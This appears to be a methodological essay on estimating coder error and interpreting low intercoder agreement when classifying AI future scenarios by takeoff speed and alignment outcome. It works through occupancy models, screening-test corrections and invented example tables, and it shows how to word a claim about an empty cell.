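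For a map, each scenario can be treated as a pond, each coder's reading as a visit, and membership of one cell as the species. Let *s* be the share of scenarios that belong in the cell and *p* the chance that a coder recognises one that does. The probability that the first coder puts a scenario there and the second doesn't is *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*). The probability that neither does is *s* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *s*), because the scenario may belong and have been missed twice, or may not belong. The researcher looks for the *s* and *p* that make the observed codes most likely.

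Suppose that, out of forty scenarios, both coders put the same two in the cell and one coder adds two more. The best fit is *p* = 2/3, with 4.5 scenarios belonging in the cell. The coders found four between them, so they probably missed about half a scenario.

However, the method fails if neither coder puts any scenario in the cell. The coders would leave the same forty blanks whether no scenario belongs there or they never recognise the ones that do. Estimating *p* requires scenarios that at least one coder found, and an empty cell has none. The researcher could use an estimate of *p* from occupied cells, but a fast, aligned future may be harder to recognise than a slow, aligned one.

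The method also gives poor estimates from two visits per site unless detection is high. MacKenzie and colleagues found this by simulating 20, 40 and 60 sites with two, five or ten visits each. They say the species should occupy more than 70% of sites if each can be visited only twice, but a cell that held 70% of the scenarios would not need the method.

*Site occupancy models with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Royle, 2006) shows that when detection is harder at some sites than at others, several models can fit the data equally well but give very different estimates of how many sites are occupied. The same problem applies when some texts are harder to code than others.

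The basic model assumes that nobody ever reports a toad at a pond without toads. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, dropped that assumption and found that even low rates of false reports distort the estimates considerably. In their simulations with five visits, 60% of sites were occupied. The basic model estimated 69% to 72% when 5% of visits to unoccupied sites produced false reports, and 76% to 82% when 10% did. Each extra visit adds another chance of a mistake, as does each extra coder under the rule that any one coder's judgment is enough.

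Their model has two solutions that fit equally well. If 80% of scenarios are members, and coders recognise 70% of members and wrongly admit 40% of non-members, the data look the same as if 20% were members, and coders recognised 40% of members and wrongly admitted 70% of non-members. Royle and Link resolve this by assuming that detection is more likely at an occupied site than at an unoccupied one. The equivalent assumption about coders seems safe for most codebooks, but it can't be tested from the codes alone.

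In *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011) separate the two kinds of error using some detections that can't be wrong, such as a captured frog. In an experiment with recorded frog calls, where they knew which sites were occupied, the basic model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. Marking a small portion of the true detections as certain made the estimates highly accurate. The nearest equivalent for scenarios is a passage in which the author plainly states every value that defines the cell. But a single such passage fills the cell, so an empty cell never has one.

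### Correcting a count with known error rates

Medicine has a simpler correction for the case where the error rates are known from elsewhere. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of cases that a test detects, and specificity is the proportion of non-cases that it correctly identifies as negative. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the estimator to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid HIV test. The test's sensitivity was 94.1% and its specificity 96.9%, so about 3% of women without HIV would test positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage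 points.

The same calculation applies to the invented alignment table. Each coder recorded "achieved" for 3 of 40 scenarios, or 7.5%. If coders are 95% accurate both when alignment is achieved and when it isn't, the corrected share is (0.075 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 2.8%, about one scenario. The standard error is nearly two scenarios, so the data are compatible with alignment being achieved in none of them.

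When coders place no scenarios in a cell, the formula gives a corrected share of zero at most. If coders recognise 73% of the cell's members and correctly keep out 98% of other scenarios, the result is −2.8%, or about minus one scenario out of forty. Edwards and colleagues treat a negative result as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the observed share. With only forty scenarios, chance can also produce a negative result, because coders with these error rates would keep all forty out of a truly empty cell 45% of the time.

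The error rates must come from validation data, texts for which the researcher knows the right answer. Edwards and colleagues had blood samples that a more reliable laboratory test had already classified, 221 with HIV and 32 without it. They consider the lack of such data perhaps the largest obstacle to using the method. The error rates must also be the same in the validation texts and the texts being studied, but coders who classify *AI 2027* accurately may do much worse on a vague essay.

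### Estimating error without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the correct answers. They considered several doctors who had recorded the same patient's history differently. The method starts with a rough guess at the true values, such as the majority answer, and compares each observer's answers with it to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

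The result can differ from the majority's choice. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, category 1 accounts for 20% of items, and two of three annotators choose it for a particular item. But those two also choose category 1 for 40% and 30%, respectively, of the items that belong in category 2. The third annotator chooses category 2 for this item, and makes that choice for only 10% of the items that belong in category 1. Multiplying the probabilities for each category gives category 1 an 11% chance of being right.

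Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on the meanings of 45 English words, using roughly a thousand sentences for most words and 20 to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, the model assigned a probability above 99% to at least 80% of its answers. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that allowing for difficult items would increase the uncertainty. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) presents such a model, in which items can differ in how hard they are and how easy they are to guess.

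A map of AI scenarios has far less data. The table below compares the number of unknown quantities with the number of independent counts from the codes for a single yes/no question, such as whether a scenario belongs in the cell. The method can't work if the unknowns outnumber the counts, however many scenarios there are. The occupancy models treat all coders as equally accurate, while Dawid and Skene's model gives each coder two error rates.

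*Unknown quantities and independent counts*

| Method | Two coders | Three coders |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy model without false entries | 2 unknowns, 2 counts | 2 unknowns, 3 counts |
| Occupancy model with false entries | 3 unknowns, 2 counts | 3 unknowns, 3 counts |
| Dawid and Skene | 5 unknowns, 3 counts | 7 unknowns, 7 counts |

Two coders are therefore enough only if false entries never happen. Three are the minimum for Dawid and Skene's method, but they leave no extra data for testing its assumptions. Even with three, if two of forty scenarios end with alignment achieved, the method has to estimate each coder's success at recognising such endings from only two texts.

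More coders would provide more data but would not correct errors the coders share. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that coders' mistakes are independent given the true value. If a story misleads all the coders in the same way, the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and assigns a high probability to the wrong value. A model that includes item difficulty can give some agreement less weight, but it requires estimating even more quantities from the same few dozen texts.

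The most practical option for a small collection is to make some validation data. The outside texts suggested earlier, mixed in without telling the coders, can serve this purpose if they belong in the cell that looks empty. But a perfect score on five texts doesn't rule out an accuracy as low as 55%, because coders who recognise only 55% of such stories would still get all five right about 5% of the time. Ten out of ten rules out anything below about 74%, and to rule out 90% the coders would need 29 in a row.

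Stories written for the test will probably also be clearer than published ones, which would make the coders look better than they are. Altering published scenarios should give a fairer test. The researcher could take a long story with a fast takeoff and a bad ending, rewrite the passages about alignment in the author's style, and leave every other ambiguity in place.

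## What can be claimed when agreement stays low

Suppose the researcher has trained the coders, rewritten the rules and tested again with new people, but alpha for alignment success is still only 0.5. By the usual conventions, the researcher should discard the variable. But without it, the researcher can't say whether anyone has written a story in which a fast takeoff goes well, so they need to understand what the low figure means.

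### Is disagreement always error?

Krippendorff warns that unreliable data can lead to wrong conclusions. Researchers can't observe unreliability directly before it causes trouble, he says, so they have to infer it from how well independent coders agree. If the data were fully reliable, a reader could use the codebook to work out from a code what the text said. A reader couldn't do that with "alignment achieved" if one coder used it for machines that obey somebody and the other for a world where people are thriving. Hayes and Krippendorff measure data against perfect reliability, because doing better than chance is not enough, and ask whether the remaining errors are tolerable for the planned analysis.

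This argument assumes that each text has one correct value, which Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) reject in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*. They coded predictions about elections, a task fairly close to coding AI scenarios, and kept finding sentences that careful people could code in more than one way. In 2020 the columnist Thomas Friedman tweeted, "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?", which predicts a win and then casts doubt on it. Another columnist, Paul Krugman, called it almost impossible for Trump to win "legitimately". Baden and colleagues count at least five valid ways to code that prediction on two variables, partly because Krugman doesn't say what an illegitimate win would involve.

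They call this *valid disagreement* and describe three sources. A text may be ambiguous because it gives too little information. It may be polysemous, carrying several meanings, as irony does. Or its meaning may be clear, but the codebook offers two equivalent ways to record it. In all three cases, a rule that forces coders to choose will raise agreement but may misdescribe the text. In an earlier study of readers' comments, only a tiny fraction of posts referred unambiguously to a conspiracy theory, so a rule that accepted only clear references would have missed most of the relevant material.

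According to Baden and colleagues, valid disagreement should recur over the same texts whoever the coders are, whereas a biased coder will differ from the others over many different texts. A researcher can therefore look for valid disagreement by giving disputed texts to more coders.

A vague rule would produce the same pattern, though. The earlier story about a research treaty is clear, but it would divide one pair of coders after another until someone fixed the continuity rule. A researcher who sees recurring disagreement can expect more of it, but still needs someone to read the passages to find out whether the text or the codebook is causing it. Baden and colleagues also propose subtracting valid disagreement before judging the coefficient. That would be fairer to studies of difficult texts, but it would also give anyone with a low score a motive to find ambiguity. Studies that make this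 adjustment should also report the unadjusted figure.

The two positions are closer than they appear. In *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data*, Krippendorff and Craggs (2016) consider coding in which a unit can have more than one value. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (2004) presents a tool for assessing the reliability of multiple interpretations. Two coders who independently record the same two readings of Friedman's tweet have reproduced each other's work.

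### Patterns and thresholds

Reidsma and Carletta argue in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that the form of disagreement matters more than its amount. They simulated 3,000 items with known labels, then corrupted the labels as a human coder might. In one version the coder made random mistakes, and in the other overused the rarest of five labels. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

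When the coder made random mistakes, the network scored better against the truth than against the coder's labels, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When the coder overused one label, the network learned that habit, and at lower kappas its score against the coder's labels was misleadingly high. This problem appeared below a kappa of about 0.55 when the network had a very strong relationship to learn, but it could appear even above the usual threshold of 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

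Random errors do little harm when a program learns from thousands of items, but in a map of forty items, one random error can fill or empty a cell. Baden and colleagues cite a simulation by Geiß that similarly suggests weak reliability can sometimes be enough in large samples, while subtle patterns in small ones require high agreement. The warning about systematic errors still applies to a map, because coders who overuse "not achieved" will empty the hopeful cells.

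Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking whether one coder's label predicts the other's among the items they disagree about. The check doesn't work for a yes/no variable, because every disagreement pairs a yes with a no. Counting how often each coder chose the gloomier value, as suggested earlier, is more useful.

No single threshold suits every purpose. Van Enschot and colleagues accept lower agreement in exploratory work than in controlled studies. A novelist looking for an untold story loses little if the map is slightly wrong, but a government that funds research because a subject looks neglected could waste a lot of money. Halpin reports a rule that 95% of codes should reach 0.8. The nine takeoff and alignment questions have 46 codes, so the rule would still be met if two codes fell short, and those two might be the ones that define the gap.

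A low alpha doesn't always mean that coders often disagree. In *Do Not Force Agreement*, Feng and Zhao (2016) cite an experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate of chance agreement rose as the coding became easier. They think it should fall, because people guess less on easy tasks. They report that alpha's inventor denies that difficulty affects whether researchers can rely on the data. When alpha is low, it is more useful to find out which texts the coders disagree about.

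### The same figure, different cells

A low alpha can leave a gap untouched.

*Invented data: length of takeoff in forty scenarios*

| | B: under a year | B: one to under ten years | B: ten years and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: under a year | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A: one to under ten years | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| A: ten years and over | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The coders agree on 60% of scenarios, and alpha is 0.38, but they agree completely about which eight scenarios have takeoffs of under a year. If both also record "alignment not achieved" for all eight, the cell for a takeoff of under a year with alignment achieved is empty on both coders' maps. Resolving their sixteen disagreements would not fill it, because all of them are about whether a longer takeoff lasts more or less than ten years.

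High average agreement, on the other hand, doesn't make a claimed gap reliable. If alpha is 0.29 for alignment, as in the earlier table, and 0.90 for each of the other eight variables, the average is still 0.83. The coders in that table disagreed about alignment in four scenarios. If one of those four has a fast takeoff and no other scenario belongs in the fast, aligned cell, whether that cell is empty depends on whose code the researcher uses.

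Coders can agree perfectly even when the definition they apply is disputed. Whether the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* counts as a success depends on whether one aligned superintelligence is enough, and a team trained to apply either answer could report an alpha of 1.

Reidsma and Carletta argue that researchers who use only some of the labels should care about disagreement on those labels. They repeat older advice to test reliability for the "distinctions that matter". On a map, those are the distinctions that keep texts out of the empty cell.

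### Remedies and what they cost

Rewriting a rule and retesting it makes sense when the recorded passages show that coders understood the rule differently. The researcher then needs new coders, who must reread every text that the rule affects. The new rule can also change the map in unexpected ways. Stacey Abrams, a US politician, predicted that Trump "will likely not win", which coders could record as a likely defeat or an unlikely win. Baden and colleagues told their coders to attach the "not" to the probability when either choice was possible. They acknowledge that rules like this make coders treat equivalent predictions differently because of their wording. On a map of AI futures, coders following the same rule would record "a fast takeoff will likely not end well" as an unlikely good outcome, which would put a pessimistic prediction in the cell for fast takeoffs that end well.

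If coders are answering different questions under one name, the researcher can split the variable, as the codebook above does with alignment. This creates more cells, and more of them will be empty for uninteresting reasons. Coders may also have to judge whether a variable applies at all, and Baden and colleagues quote Krippendorff and Craggs's warning that people do this much less reliably than they choose between values. Splitting the variable may also divide the original gap. The narratives might include fast takeoffs after which AI follows a small group's intentions, but none after which it follows the wider public's. That result is more informative, but the gap is no longer the one the researcher set out to test.

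Merging values takes less work because nobody has to reread anything. In the table above, combining the two longer bands into "a year or more" raises alpha from 0.38 to 1 and does not change the cell for takeoffs of under a year. But if the gap were in the middle band, with no aligned scenario lasting between one and ten years and several lasting longer, the merger would put those longer scenarios in the combined cell. The gap would disappear even though nobody had found a new text.

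Coders could instead record every value a text supports, with a passage for each. This differs from "mixed", because when a text has two readings, only one may be true in the story. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers a program called mvn-Alpha for testing codes with multiple values.

Allowing multiple values gives coders more decisions to make, and a cautious coder may tick every value, which would leave no cell empty. Baden and colleagues add that a list of values loses any meaning that comes from their combination, such as the joke in a satire. Krippendorff is stricter in his guide to ATLAS.ti. He treats two codes for what should be a single-valued choice as a confusion, perhaps caused by a careless coder or unclear instructions, and considers the agreement figure unfit to publish until someone corrects the confusion.

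For more detail, a researcher can estimate the probability that a text belongs in each cell from the share of coders who put it there. Baden and colleagues value such repeated coding because it shows how prominent each reading is, but the estimates are rough. If three of six coders choose a cell, the 95% interval for the share among similar coders runs from about 12% to 88%. The share also describes readers rather than the scenario, so an even split over whether an ambiguous ending is a success doesn't make it half a success. Small probabilities also add up across texts. If ten texts each had an independent 5% chance of belonging in a cell, the cell would be empty only 60% of the time, even though nobody could point to a text that clearly belongs there.

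Finally, the researcher can drop the variable. This is honest and quick, but the researcher can then make no claim about a gap defined by that variable. Baden and colleagues worry that when a whole field does this, researchers end up studying whatever is easy to code. A map without alignment would still be reliable on takeoff, but it would omit what many of its readers most want to know.

### Testing one cell

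None of these remedies has to cover the whole map. A researcher who wants to make a claim about one cell can concentrate on the texts that might belong in it:

1. List every text that some coder put in the cell, and every text that a single disputed code keeps out of it. A code is disputed if another coder chose differently, if the coder marked it as inferred, or if someone has publicly objected to it.
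2. Mix these texts with undisputed ones and give them to fresh coders who have only the codebook and glossary.
3. Compare the passages that the coders recorded. Correct the slips, and keep every reading that the text supports.
4. Draw the map once for each coder and once for each remaining reading.

The cell is *occupied* if at least one text belongs there under every reading of that text. It is *empty under every reading* if no reading of any text puts it there. Otherwise it is *undetermined*.

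The example below has six scenarios, so the fresh coders can read all of them. "Fast" means takeoff lasts under a year.

*Invented data: six scenarios, two original coders and four fresh ones*

| Scenario | Coder A | Coder B | Fresh coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harbour" | Fast, not achieved | Fast, not achieved | All: fast, not achieved |
| "Long Thaw" | Slow, achieved | Slow, achieved | All: slow, achieved |
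| "Orchard" | Slow, achieved | Slow, achieved | All: slow, achieved |
| "Relay" | Slow, achieved | Fast, achieved | All: slow, achieved |
| "Ninth Floor" | Fast, not achieved | Slow, achieved | All: fast, not achieved |
| "Quiet House" | Fast, not achieved | Fast, achieved | Two: fast, achieved; two: fast, not achieved |

The researcher wants to know about fast takeoff with alignment achieved, so the last three scenarios go on the list. Coder B put "Relay" and "Quiet House" in that cell. Neither coder put "Ninth Floor" there, but A coded it as fast with alignment not achieved, and B coded it as slow with alignment achieved. It would belong in the cell if A was right about speed and B was right about alignment. If A was instead right about alignment and B about speed, it would belong in the cell for slow takeoff with alignment not achieved.

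The passages explain two of the disputes. In "Relay", B counted from the day a company announced human-level AI, although the narrator says that AI had matched professionals two years earlier. In "Ninth Floor", B coded a cheerful forecast that a character reads aloud in the first chapter, and missed that events turn out differently. Both are slips, and the fresh coders didn't repeat them.

"Quiet House" ends with the line "They did everything we asked, and we had learned what not to ask." Every coder copied that sentence. Some think the systems follow people's intentions because they do everything people ask. Others think people have given up asking for things the systems would refuse. If the line had one clear meaning that each coder would recognise 90% of the time, the chance of at least two of the four fresh coders misreading it would be only about 5%. They also applied the same rule to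 the same words, so the text is the likely cause of the disagreement, and the researcher should keep both readings.

*Number of scenarios in each cell of the invented example*

| | Fast, achieved | Fast, not achieved | Slow, achieved | Slow, not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Coder B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Recoded, "Quiet House" achieved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Recoded, "Quiet House" not achieved | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
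| State of the cell | Undetermined | Occupied | Occupied | Empty under every reading |

Two of the fresh coders produced the third map and two produced the fourth. Coder A made no slips, but a researcher who relied on A alone would have reported two gaps, only one of which holds up.

A larger collection of ten scenarios with two readings each would give 1,024 possible maps. The researcher doesn't need to draw them all, because the three definitions apply to each text separately. But a dispute about a definition, such as whether every superintelligence must be aligned, affects all the texts together, so the researcher needs one complete map under each definition.

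A scenario coded "not stated" doesn't make a cell undetermined, because nothing in the scenario supports placing it in that cell. The researcher should still report the number of "not stated" scenarios and list "open" scenarios beside the map.

The test is practical for a typical collection. If the list has five scenarios and the researcher adds five undisputed ones, four new coders need about sixty hours in total at ninety minutes per scenario, as much time as one coder spends on all forty. The test won't catch a scenario that both original coders confidently put in the same wrong place, unless it happens to be one of the five undisputed scenarios added. Planted texts offer some protection against this.

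### Wording the claim

For the six scenarios, a researcher could defend this statement:

None of the six scenarios we collected combines a takeoff of a year or more with alignment not achieved. None of our six coders classified any scenario that way, and we found no reading that would support doing so. We cannot say whether any scenario combines a takeoff of under a year with alignment achieved, because our coders split three to three on the last line of "Quiet House". The codebook, passages and original codes are available.

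This one goes too far:

> Nobody has imagined a fast takeoff that ends well. Our average alpha of 0.83 confirms this gap is real, which suggests such a future is unlikely.

"Nobody" covers every author, but the researcher read only six texts. Average agreement doesn't show how reliably the alignment codes were applied, and the gap depends on those codes. No level of agreement could show that a future is unlikely. "Ends well" is also broader than "alignment achieved", which doesn't cover how people fare.

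The undetermined cell may still help writers choose what to write next. At most one of the six scenarios belongs there, and its readers disagree about whether the machines were obedient, so there is plenty of room for a story that explains how a fast takeoff could go well.
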